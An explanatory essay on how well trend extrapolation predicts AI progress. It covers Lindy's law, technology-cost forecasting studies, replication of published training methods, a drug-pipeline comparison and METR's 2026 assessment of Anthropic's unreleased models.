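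A more recent extrapolation was also too low, and by much more. From data up to April 2026, researchers predicted that time horizons on tasks a model has to do without writing out intermediate steps could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, by the same researchers, estimates that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, probably has a horizon of 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is loose because Astra solves nearly all their tasks.

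S-curves can forecast well where the data already cover the bend. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used scores from thousands of open models on six benchmarks. They fitted an S-curve to the best scores at each level of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and checked whether models from the next few months stayed under it. On four of the benchmarks, the share that did was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On difficult mathematics problems, newer models kept beating the curve with the same compute, so the apparent ceiling was only the best that training methods could do at the time. They tested only amounts of compute that the older models had already covered, so even the four successes do not show that an S-curve can predict beyond its data.

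### When the bend will come

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander grants that every exponential must eventually flatten, but argues that we can't infer from this when it will happen. He lists forecasters who predicted a flattening too early. The United Nations kept predicting that falling birth rates would level off in countries where they went on falling. Official forecasters assumed year after year that solar installations were about to level off, but installations kept growing. These examples show that people can predict a flattening too early, but he includes only misses, so we can't tell from them how often this happens.

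Alexander writes that the best way to predict when a trend will bend is to understand what produces it. Someone who knows how fast a disease spreads and how many people can catch it can forecast when the epidemic will peak. An engineer could have worked out the top speed of a ramjet, and an economist could have predicted that no country would pay for anything faster. He thinks we have only part of that understanding for AI. Forecasters know roughly how long companies can go on building data centres, but not how long researchers will keep finding new sources of training data, or why larger models work better.

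For a process that one does not understand, he proposes Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a thing will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already. One can derive it in a few lines. Suppose a trend is T years old and will last L years in total, and that the present is equally likely to fall anywhere in its life. The fraction of its life already past, T/L, is then equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The trend lasts at least Z more years if L is at least T + Z, which means that this fraction is at most T/(T + Z). So:

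P(at least Z more years) = T / (T + Z)

Alexander counts the era of ever larger models from 2019, so the trend is seven years old (T = 7). The formula gives it a 7/9, or 78%, chance of lasting two more years, which leaves the 22% chance of ending sooner that he cites. It has a 58% chance of lasting five more years and a 50% chance of lasting seven. Seven more years is the median, though he calls it the average. The average is infinite because the formula gives so much probability to extremely long durations.

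The formula assumes that today is a random moment in the trend's life. Total lifetimes then follow a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1. If the exponent were 2, the chance of the trend lasting two more years would be (7/9)², or 60%, and its median remaining life would fall from seven years to less than three. The data on AI give no reason to prefer one exponent over another, and Alexander admits that he does not know what the assumption means in this case.

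The answer also depends on when the trend began. Models have improved as they grew since about 2019, but they have improved at the recent pace only since 2024. If we count from the kink that Ho and colleagues found, T is about two and a half years, and the chance of a change within two years doubles to 44%. The lower figure is about whether models will keep improving, and the 44% is about whether they will keep improving at the present rate. Neither figure shows whether the next change will be a slowdown or another speed-up like the last one.

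People also tend to ask how long a trend will last when its cost becomes alarming or a new product disappoints, rather than at random moments. If such doubts are more common shortly before a real bend, the formula makes the trend look safer than it is. The formula also ignores relevant knowledge about AI, such as how fast the cost of training has been rising. Alexander would agree that such knowledge should take priority over the formula. He demands that people who expect an early bend either set out their model of the process or explain why they reject Lindy's law.

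A trend made up of successive S-curves continues only if a new method takes over when the last one flattens, and nothing guarantees that the next method will arrive in time. Defenders of the exponential often say that the limits of each method don't matter because another will replace it. Alexander's chart of the airspeed record shows three or four generations of engine succeeding one another this way, but the record has stood since the last generation reached its limit. AI research has also had long stretches of reduced funding and interest, the "AI winters", usually dated from 1974 to 1980 and from 1987 to 2000. Defenders can point out that these winters are hard to see in a graph of how well computers played chess, so capability can keep improving even when funding and interest fall. But chess is only one game, and chess programs also benefited from faster computers, which kept coming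 regardless of what happened to AI research.

A forecaster who lists the known methods and concludes that they will soon run out is likely to be too pessimistic, because the list omits methods nobody has thought of yet. In early September 2024, such a list might well have left out reasoning models. The opposite mistake is to assume that new methods will always arrive in time to keep the trend going. The history of trends in other technologies gives some idea of how much weight to give each view.

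### The record of other technologies

Anecdotes do not settle how often extrapolation works. People who extended the trend in solar power were right, but anyone who extended Spain's past economic growth in 2009 would have been badly wrong for years. To test extrapolation systematically, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, gathered the costs and production volumes of 62 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to beer and aluminium, over periods of 10 to 39 years. For each past date, they used only the data available by then to forecast later costs with each of six proposed laws, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs.

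The generalised form of Moore's law holds that cost falls exponentially with time. Wright's law, which an aircraft engineer proposed in 1936, holds that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total quantity ever produced doubles. Of the laws the study compared in full, Wright's gave the best forecasts, and Moore's were nearly as good. For all of these laws, errors grew as the forecasts reached further ahead, with the square root of the error, measured in logarithms, rising by about 0.025 a year. The study dropped a sixth law, which combined Moore's and Wright's, because it matched past data well but made large and erratic errors on new data. Adding parameters often has this effect, which is a good reason to distrust the table of fits that favoured the S-curves.

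Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the errors should be. They described the logarithm of a technology's cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + noise

Each year the cost changes by a typical amount μ plus a random shock, and the shocks add up instead of cancelling out. If a forecaster estimates μ from the last m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead, the variance of the error is

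K² · (τ + τ²/m)

where K is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks. The first term comes from future shocks. The second comes from having estimated the slope wrongly, and it grows with the square of the distance, because a slope that is a little off carries the forecast further astray every year.

They tested the formula on 53 technologies with 6,391 forecasts, each from only six years of data and reaching up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with distance much as predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large, since shocks tend to persist from one year to the next. To allow for this, Farmer and Lafond replaced the bracket with A*/(1 + θ²), where θ measures the persistence and

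A* = −2θ + (1 + 2(m−1)θ/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m)

With θ set to 0.63, the formula matched the errors at nearly every distance.

Their example is the price of solar modules, which stood at $0.82 per watt in 2013. From 33 yearly changes they estimated a μ of −0.10 and a K of 0.15. For 2030, τ is 17, and the calculation goes as follows:

- The central forecast is 0.82 · e^(−0.10 · 17), or about $0.15 per watt.
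- The bracket τ + τ²/m is 17 + 289/33, or 25.8, and A*/(1 + θ²) comes to 47.4.
- The standard deviation of the logarithm is 0.15 · √47.4, or 1.03, so two standard deviations are a factor of nearly 8 in either direction.

The 95% range therefore runs from about 2 cents to about $1.18. There is about a 5% chance that the price will be no lower in 2030 than in 2013, since it would have to be 1.65 standard deviations above the central forecast. The price is fairly likely to fall, but how far is very uncertain, even with 33 years of data. The range is wide partly because module prices strayed far from their trend line in the early 2000s.

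Farmer and Lafond left out 13 of their original 66 technologies because these had not clearly improved over the whole record. One was nuclear power, which became more expensive. A forecaster working partway through the period could not have known which technologies to leave out, so the results make extrapolation look somewhat more reliable than it is. The remaining 53 include several whose trends changed abruptly, and the formula still held. In forecasts more than about eleven years ahead, progress tended to be slightly slower than the trend implied.

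Language models are harder to forecast than solar panels because their record is much shorter and because technologies that improve faster also have larger shocks. Farmer and Lafond found this pattern across their whole sample but knew of no reason to expect it. The cost of DNA sequencing fell fastest in the sample, with a μ of −0.84 and shocks nearly as large as its yearly progress. METR's time horizon doubles every 129 days, a growth rate of 1.96 on the same scale, which is more than twice as fast as the fall in sequencing costs.

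One can put these numbers into the formula as an illustration. Farmer and Lafond fitted two curves to the relation between speed and noise, and for a growth rate of 1.96 they give a K of about 0.8 or 1.5. Take three years of data and a forecast two years ahead:

| | K = 0.8 | K = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Central forecast of growth | 50-fold | 50-fold |
| Chance of no growth at all | 1% | 11% |
| Chance of doubling every seven months or more slowly | 19% | 31% |

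These percentages are rough because Farmer and Lafond tested their formula on costs, not on task lengths, and no technology in their sample improved as fast as the time horizon has. Some further growth over two years is still likely on either assumption, but a return to METR's original seven-month pace, or a slower one, would be quite ordinary by the standards of other technologies.

When production of a technology grows roughly exponentially, one cannot tell whether its costs fell because years went by or because people kept making more of it. Moore's law, which ties cost to time, and Wright's law, which ties cost to cumulative production, then make nearly the same forecasts. Nagy and colleagues found this kind of growth in almost every technology in their data. A follow-up study, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that when one law's forecast was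 badly wrong, the other's was usually wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount.

If production stopped growing exponentially, costs would keep falling at the same rate under Moore's law but more slowly under Wright's law. Few of the technologies in the data ever had a significant drop in yearly production, so the good record of simple extrapolation comes almost entirely from industries that were still expanding. That record offers little guidance on what would happen to language models if investment in them stopped growing.

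## From a published result to a product: what survives

A trend line combines the results of a whole field, so it doesn't show what became of any single idea. Premise 3 of the pipeline argument is that good research results usually reach products. This is false for published methods, because most of those announced as improvements to language models are never used in a large training run. A defender of the argument could make the weaker claim that enough methods are adopted to keep models improving. That depends on how many are adopted and how much each one adds.

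A method typically starts by showing a gain in a small model. Other researchers try to reproduce the gain. A laboratory then checks whether it holds in a larger model, decides to use the method in an expensive training run, and releases the resulting model. Nobody has followed all published methods through these stages, but several groups have retested batches of methods under the same conditions.

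### Replication

Optimizers are one closely studied group of published methods. An optimizer is the rule for adjusting a network's parameters, its internal numbers, after each batch of text. Most developers have long used one called AdamW, and the inventors of rival optimizers typically claim that theirs train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) tested ten of these rivals in models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. It compared how much text each optimizer needed to reach the same loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The speed-up was the amount AdamW would need divided by the amount the rival needed.

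Much of the claimed advantage came from poor settings for AdamW. Every optimizer has settings that people choose before training, such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment. Several of the rival papers took their AdamW settings from the published recipe for GPT-3. In a model with 100 million parameters, changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast, a gain as large as most of those claimed for the rivals. Wen and colleagues then tuned every optimizer's settings, one at a time, until no change helped. After that, no rival was more than about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW.

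Changes to the network's design have a similar record. For *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Narang, Fedus and colleagues rebuilt more than 40 modifications of the transformer in one codebase and compared them with a standard model of 223 million parameters. They used the same settings throughout and tested language understanding, summarisation, question answering and translation. Most modifications made no meaningful difference. Those that helped were mainly small changes, changes that made the model larger or slower, and methods first developed in the same codebase. To check for mistakes, the group asked the inventors of 12 methods to review the new code. The six who replied all said it was correct.

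Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise at Tencent with newer modifications and models of 1.2 billion parameters. They tested 19 modifications (their count of 20 includes the unmodified baseline). They also trained the baseline three times from different random starting points to measure how much scores vary by chance. On the average of 12 benchmarks, six modifications scored clearly above the baseline, six scored clearly below it, and seven showed no clear difference. But with 19 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or 62%. Only two of the six improvements remained after a correction for this. One of those two then failed to train at 3 billion parameters in all three attempts.

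Two out of 19 may understate how many of the methods were good. Zhao and colleagues retrained seven promising methods, most of which had missed the corrected threshold, at 3 billion parameters, and all seven beat the baseline. However, they trained the larger baseline only once, so one unlucky run could make all seven look better than they are. They also used the same settings for every method, which puts any method that needs different ones at a disadvantage. Many of the optimizer papers made the opposite mistake and gave the old method bad settings.

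The choice of measure also matters. Zhao and colleagues found that one replacement for the transformer's standard attention formula had a loss only 2.4% above the baseline's, which on its own would suggest it was nearly as good, but it scored 16 percentage points lower on the benchmarks.

### From small models to large ones

A gain that replicates can still shrink as models grow. In the smallest models that Wen and colleagues trained, the optimizer Muon was about 1.3 times as fast as AdamW. At 1.2 billion parameters it was 1.1 times as fast, and benchmark scores no longer improved. A curve fitted to 16 training runs predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion.

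Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) got a different result in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*. Muon and two similar optimizers stayed nearly 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters when the learning rate and other settings changed with model size by rules the group had worked out. With the wrong rules, the advantage quickly vanished. If they are right, the advantage faded in earlier tests mostly because of how people had adjusted the settings for larger models.

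Such disagreements are hard to resolve because a tiny difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute. Loss L falls roughly as a power of training compute C:

L ∝ C^(−α)

For small changes this gives

dC/C = −(1/α) · dL/L

Some estimates put α as low as 0.05. Qiu and colleagues point out that a 2% difference in loss then corresponds to about a 40% difference in compute. A badly chosen learning rate that raises the loss by 2% can therefore hide the whole advantage of the best optimizers. Extrapolation makes this worse. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues, 2026) showed that fitting a separate curve to each optimizer gives poorly determined results, which is a good reason to doubt the prediction for 7 billion parameters.

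The dispute continued through 2026. In June, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) presented Hyperball, an addition to existing optimizers that holds the overall size of the parameters and their updates constant, and reported a speed-up of 20 to 30% in models of up to 1.2 billion parameters. In July, *Hyperball May Not Be a Free Lunch* (2026) reproduced the behaviour of such optimizers just by changing how Muon's learning rate varies during training. In October, *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026) reported that one optimizer gave the lowest loss with small batches of text and another with large ones. More than a year after the first study, researchers still have no general answer to which optimizer is best.

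Reinforcement learning has the same problem. According to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), methods that look better with little compute can turn out worse with a lot. The study, by Khatri and colleagues, describes a model's score R as an S-curve in compute:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steep the rise is. Suppose two methods both start at 20%, with a B of 1. The first has a ceiling of 60% and makes half its gain after 1,000 hours of computing on one chip. The second has a ceiling of 80% but needs 5,000 hours to make half its gain. After 1,000 hours the first method leads 40% to 30%, so a group that had only enough compute for this short test would publish it as the better method. But after 20,000 hours the second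 method leads 68% to 58%.

Khatri and colleagues argue that one can estimate the ceiling from the early part of a run. It is usually hard to tell from early data where an S-curve will level off, but a laboratory can check the estimates by running some methods to the end. This takes a lot of computation. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that the whole study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours on a single chip). The resulting recipe combined only existing techniques.

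### Getting into a training run

Even when a method works at scale, somebody still has to risk a large training run on it. The method may save 10%, while a run that breaks down halfway can waste far more than that. When Wen and colleagues wrote their first paper, none of the new optimizers was widely used. The notable exception to this caution was the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which trained Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters, with a variant of Muon. K2 is far above the size at which Muon would fall behind according to Wen and colleagues' curve. It proves that Muon can train a very large model, but not that AdamW would have done worse, because testing that would mean training the model twice.

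A company can also drop a line of research for reasons that have little to do with how well it works. DeepMind trained a single network, Gato, on many tasks, from playing games to controlling a robot arm. *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, a 2022 essay with later notes by its author, blames the end of that research on ChatGPT's success, after which Google merged its two AI laboratories and told DeepMind to concentrate on a competing language model. The essay also discusses automated architecture search, in which computers look for better network designs. Its author once followed the field with interest but came to think that the same compute was more useful in a larger standard model.

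Other ideas fail because they come too early. The essay mentions papers that trained one model on both text and images, which was the right idea, but the researchers lacked the data and compute to make it work. Such a method can succeed years after publication. Methods also change between the paper and the product. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, did well in Narang and colleagues' tests and are now common, but the 2025 versions barely resemble those of 2021.

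The last stage, release, applies to a whole model rather than a single method, so a company that holds back a finished model also holds back every method in it.

### A few changes carry most of the gain

Skarupke describes progress as many small steps adding up. Anson Ho and others estimated in 2024 that better methods had cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. To find out which steps had mattered, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues switched well-known improvements on and off in a small transformer, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). Most made training less than twice as efficient. All the tested changes together, including the move to the transformer itself, gave a factor of 7.9, compared with 21.7 if their separate effects were multiplied. Because improvements overlap, multiplying the gains reported in separate papers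 gives too high a total.

Most of the missing gain, they argue, came from two changes that are worth more the more compute a developer has. One was the replacement of the LSTM, an older type of network, by the transformer. In their experiments, with models of at most 29 million parameters, the transformer needed about 8 times less compute than an LSTM to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Extended to the training runs of 2023, the advantage comes to a factor of 352. The other change was a correction to the balance between model size and amount of text, after researchers found that an influential rule from 2020 had called for too little text. It contributed a factor of 3.7. Everything else contributed 2.6:

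352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

On a logarithmic scale, the two large changes make up 88% of the total.

The factor of 352 is extrapolated a long way from tiny models, and it depends heavily on the slope of the LSTM's curve. Few researchers have tuned LSTMs at scale, so the LSTM could be another weak baseline. The reconstruction also falls short of the 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. Even so, the pattern of a few large changes and many small ones does not depend on the exact figure. In a sensitivity check, the two changes still accounted for most of the gain when the difference between the slopes was 25% larger or smaller.

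Some of the gap may be due to better training text. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026) describes an experiment by Patel and Han, who combined each year's public model recipe from 2019 to 2025 with each year's public text collections. At their largest budget, which was still very small, newer text made training 12 times as efficient and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. They warn against concluding that work on models hardly mattered. They think it mainly made large runs possible, by preventing the breakdowns that come with more parameters and chips. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also suggests that most of what people call algorithmic progress might be better data and a handful of changes that help at large scale.

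A research pipeline is hard to judge because a method whose value grows with compute may look unimpressive in a small test. Some methods that seem to fail now could later produce the largest gains. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers the extreme case, in which a better algorithm improves a model only if the compute to exploit it already exists. Progress from such methods would then stop if compute stopped growing, however many of them researchers had published.

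### How long the successful methods took

Google researchers published the transformer in June 2017. Google began using BERT, a transformer, to interpret search queries 28 months later, in October 2019. ChatGPT, the first product that the public recognized as a transformer product, came out in November 2022, 65 months after the transformer was published.

Reinforcement learning for reasoning has no single founding paper. An early precursor is STaR, published in March 2022 by Eric Zelikman and others. They had a model write out its reasoning, kept the reasoning that led to right answers, and trained the model on it. OpenAI released a preview of o1 30 months later, in September 2024. It has not published exactly how it trained o1, so STaR's influence on it is a guess. The idea then spread quickly. DeepSeek published its R1 recipe in January 2025, and Anthropic released a model with a reasoning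 mode in February, five months after o1's preview.

Both methods took about two and a half years to reach a major product. We can't infer the usual lag from two successes picked with hindsight, since many methods from the same years haven't reached a product yet or have been forgotten.

Networks without attention are among the ideas that have not yet reached products. In 2021, Google researchers drew a good deal of notice with MLP-Mixer, an image model made only of simple layers called multilayer perceptrons, and similar designs for text followed. *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* considered it plausible that such networks would do as well as transformers at scale. A later note in the essay calls them surprisingly competitive in research but distinctly inferior, and "not used in practice". Attention was still standard in 2026. Zhao and colleagues built their baseline on the attention-based design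 that the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models share, and Skarupke's list of unused approaches still included the better-known state-space models. The makers of the leading closed models keep their designs secret, so outsiders can't rule out an exception.

### Would a new method now arrive faster?

In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander argues that a new approach to AI would now get from invention to product faster than the transformer did. He is responding to people who believe that human-level AI must be far away because it needs a new kind of system. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, he writes, but developers spent most of that time scaling up. The data centres now exist, so if somebody invents a better approach in 2030, any leading laboratory that believes in it can quickly give it as much compute as it needs.

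Such an invention could also come soon. Alexander applies Lindy's law to the transformer, which is nine years old, and gets a 25% chance that an equally important idea comes within three years, with a median wait of nine years.

The rapid spread of reasoning models partly supports him. Laboratories could adopt that method within months because it further trains a network they already had. Replacing the transformer would mean starting again from pretraining, and a developer with enough compute would still have to learn how best to use it. Gundlach and colleagues discuss a 2020 rule that led developers to use the wrong amount of text until researchers corrected it in 2022, five years after the transformer appeared. The group expects that finding the best way to scale another design might take similar effort.

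Alexander believes that laboratories will not risk new paradigms while language models keep improving with scale. If scaling stalled, he expects a few months of confusion while they tried the proposals they already had. But he offers no evidence that this would take months rather than years, and by his own account nobody would have tested those proposals at scale beforehand. On his argument, the large-scale test would happen more quickly, but replication and tuning would take as long as before.

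### The drug pipeline

Drug development is a useful comparison because companies have to register their trials, so people can count the failures. BIO, an American industry association, published success rates for the years 2011 to 2020:

| Stage | Share that moves on |
|---|---|
| First human trials (phase I) | 52% |
| Trials for early signs of benefit (phase II) | 29% |
| Large trials (phase III) | 58% |
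| Application for US approval | 91% |

Multiplying the success rates of each phase gives a drug entering its first human trial a 7.9% chance of approval. The failure rate is highest in phase II, at 71%, when companies first learn whether a drug helps patients. For a language model method, the equivalent of phase II is the step to a larger model. Methods do not obviously fare better than drugs. Only 2 of the 19 methods in Zhao and colleagues' study passed the strict test, and someone would still have to decide whether to use them.

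A technology can progress steadily despite a low success rate, but a full pipeline does not guarantee progress. In *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (2012), Jack Scannell and colleagues found that the number of new drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending halved about every nine years between 1950 and 2010. They named this Eroom's law ("Moore" spelled backwards). Over the same decades, chemists learned to make and screen far more molecules, and companies never ran short of candidates. In a 2020 follow-up, Scannell and others found that the decline had stopped around 2010.

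One of their explanations also fits optimizers. Each new drug has to improve on all the good drugs that already exist, many of them now cheap, so the standard rises with every success. A new optimizer likewise has to beat a well-tuned AdamW. Two of their other explanations fit less well. Regulators grew more cautious with each drug scandal, but a new optimizer doesn't need a regulator's approval. Companies also relied too heavily on screening many molecules against isolated targets, which predicted poorly what would work in patients. Small models are an imperfect guide to large ones too, but a laboratory can find out within weeks whether a result carries over, while a drug company needs years.

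A laboratory can also combine many small improvements in the same language model, whereas a new heart drug does not help a cancer patient.

### Two pipelines with invented numbers

A hypothetical laboratory tries 200 published methods in a year. Four in ten replicate, a quarter of those still help in a large model, and the laboratory adopts half of that quarter. This leaves ten methods, each of which makes training 8% more efficient. Some years later the literature has doubled, but only one replicated method in twenty still helps in a large model, because the easy gains are gone, and each improves efficiency by only 2%.

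| | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Methods tried | 200 | 400 |
| Replicate in a small model | 80 | 160 |
| Still help in a large model | 20 | 8 |
| Adopted | 10 | 4 |
| Gain from each | 8% | 2% |
| Combined gain, multiplied | 2.16-fold | 1.08-fold |
| Combined gain, allowing for overlap | 1.68-fold | 1.05-fold |

The last row assumes that improvements overlap as much as they did in Gundlach and colleagues' experiment, where the predicted total was 21.7 and the measured total was 7.9, which is 21.7 raised to the power 0.67.

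In the earlier year, 95% of the methods fail, but the laboratory still needs about 40% less compute for the same result. In the later year, researchers publish twice as much, but 99% of the methods fail and progress almost stops. Progress slows in this example because the surviving methods become both rarer and weaker, and the number of papers does not show either change. If the four surviving methods of the later year had each added 8%, the combined gain would still have been 1.23-fold after overlap.

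Both columns leave out rare large changes. A single method that made training ten times as efficient would raise efficiency more than four years at the earlier year's pace, and would make up for even the later year's slow progress. A laboratory in the later position would need to find such a method to keep progressing.

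## Unreleased models as evidence of what comes next

A method in a paper still has to replicate and work in a larger model, and someone has to be willing to risk a training run on it. The methods in a model that a laboratory has trained but not released have already met these conditions. They worked together at full size, and the laboratory can measure the result instead of predicting it. Trained models therefore support premise 2 of the pipeline argument, that better things already exist, much better than papers do.

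Premise 3 is safer too, because only the release remains, but some models fail at that step. Some cost too much to run. OpenAI charged 30 times as much for input to GPT-4.5 as for input to GPT-4o, and withdrew GPT-4.5 from its developer API less than five months after launch. Others turn out to be unsafe or hardly better than the previous model. A company may also hold back a good model because a better one is nearly ready or, as AI Frontiers argues, because it gains more from using the model in its own research than from selling it.

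Outsiders usually learn about internal models from leaks and company announcements. In autumn 2026, they also got a measurement made by people who do not work for the company.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their assessment on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. METR's staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of how efficient pretraining and reinforcement learning had become, figures on training compute and headcount, internal surveys, and forecasts for a future model. They also interviewed about 15 key employees on a range of topics, excluding the most sensitive ones. Anthropic refused a few of their requests for data. It didn't pay METR but supplied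 free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

Three of the unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, were recent. The Indian Express reports that Model 2 finished training in July and that the other two had finished by October. METR also identified a model it calls Unreleased 2022, which had stayed internal for about four years.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main published evidence is the growth of the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared two slopes:

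acceleration = (AECI points per year since October 2025) / (AECI points per year before)

The result was 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. By this measure, Anthropic made about as much progress in the past year as it "did between October 2023 and October 2025" (METR, quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*).

Different methods and data give different results. The last column below shows each ratio multiplied by twelve, which is the number of months the same progress would have taken at the earlier pace.

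| Estimate | Acceleration | Months of earlier progress made in the past year |
|---|---|---|
| METR's main AECI estimate | 1.9 | 23 |
| Its 95% interval | 1.5 to 2.8 | 18 to 34 |
| Range under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 | 13 to 35 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 | 17 |
| Anthropic's figure in its document on Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 | 20 |

The 95% interval covers only statistical noise under METR's preferred method. Other reasonable methods give results as low as 1.1, which would be hardly any acceleration. METR's staff therefore would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or to 3.

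METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower, at 1.4, when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the growth since then is only a correction and 1.9 is too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Scores across the industry would then be a poorer guide to real ability, which would be a reason to trust Anthropic's own series more than the combined one.

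METR's reason for choosing October 2025 as the dividing line also matters. Ho and colleagues found that a program searching for a change of slope often reports one in simulated data that has none. If METR chose the date because the curve seemed to bend there, its interval is too narrow. But the date is exactly a year before the assessment ended, so it is a fairly natural choice.

*Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German reprint of METR's summary, lists further reasons the estimate could be wrong. It may be too high because the AECI concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, because causes other than AI contributed to Anthropic's research, or because the company's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. It may be too low because some growth rates seem to have risen again recently, because Anthropic is automating more of its research, or because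 the AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects. METR is also unsure how far the acceleration extends to broad or vaguely defined work. Its team disagreed about the evidence, and most but not all members support the factor of two.

### What the unreleased models add to the estimate

Anthropic published its own figure of 1.7 when it released Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not yet released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The difference of 0.2 is small compared with the interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so the new models changed the number only a little and matter more for the shape of the curve.

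With public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Mythos Preview in April 2026 and otherwise improved at its old pace. A single jump raises the line once and leaves its slope unchanged, whereas a faster pace takes later models further and further above the old line. To tell the two apart, one needs models that came after the jump, and the newest of these were still internal. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the single-jump account was defensible until METR added the internal models and is not defensible now. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

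The internal models are good but not conclusive evidence against a single jump. The three recent ones come from one company and finished training within about four months of each other. They probably share many methods, so they are not three independent tests. A second jump in the summer of 2026 would look much like a faster pace until more models had followed.

### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any information that was not already public, and METR could disclose any removals and whether its conclusions depended on the missing material, which they did. METR writes that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that some of the redactions are hard to describe without revealing what they hide. Anthropic told METR that it wanted to withhold confidential information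 that could speed up other AI developers.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that a public account of what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster, increasing the risks METR worries about. He added that he agreed with many of METR's conclusions.

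Outsiders can still check part of the estimate by scoring Anthropic's released models themselves, recomputing the slopes, and seeing how much the result depends on the starting date or on one unusual model. They cannot test an internal model until the company releases it, as it did in November with Mythos 5.2, a variant of Model 3. If independent scores for Mythos 5.2 fell well below those METR reported for Model 3, that would be a reason to doubt METR's other scores, although a variant may score somewhat differently.

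Outsiders cannot check METR's reasoning about causes at all, including its view that most of the present acceleration comes from AI. METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgment more than it should for a question this important.

Mowshowitz suspects that the AECI is only the part of the case that METR was allowed to publish, and that the hidden part is stronger. He may be right, since METR found the hidden evidence more informative. But METR also writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to fit it together. The hidden evidence could therefore have made METR's conclusion more cautious rather than more confident.

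The terms for later work look better. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had given six METR employees office space, company computers and roughly the same internal access as its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the employees may publish without prior approval, and that Anthropic may remove only limited categories such as customer data, privileged information and certain details of model design. McCandlish also promised a report "in the coming weeks" with Anthropic's own analysis of how fast it is progressing and where it stands against its safety policy.

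### How far internal models are ahead

METR's list of time horizons covers only public frontier models, and METR sometimes adds a model long after its release or leaves it out. Readers therefore cannot use the list to tell how far the companies' internal models are ahead of the listed ones.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, comes closest to directly comparing internal models with publicly documented ones. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning. They also gave METR private information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. All four companies confirmed that these were their best models at the time, according to a machine-generated summary, URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*. METR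 found none of them significantly more capable than the best publicly documented models as of 19 May.

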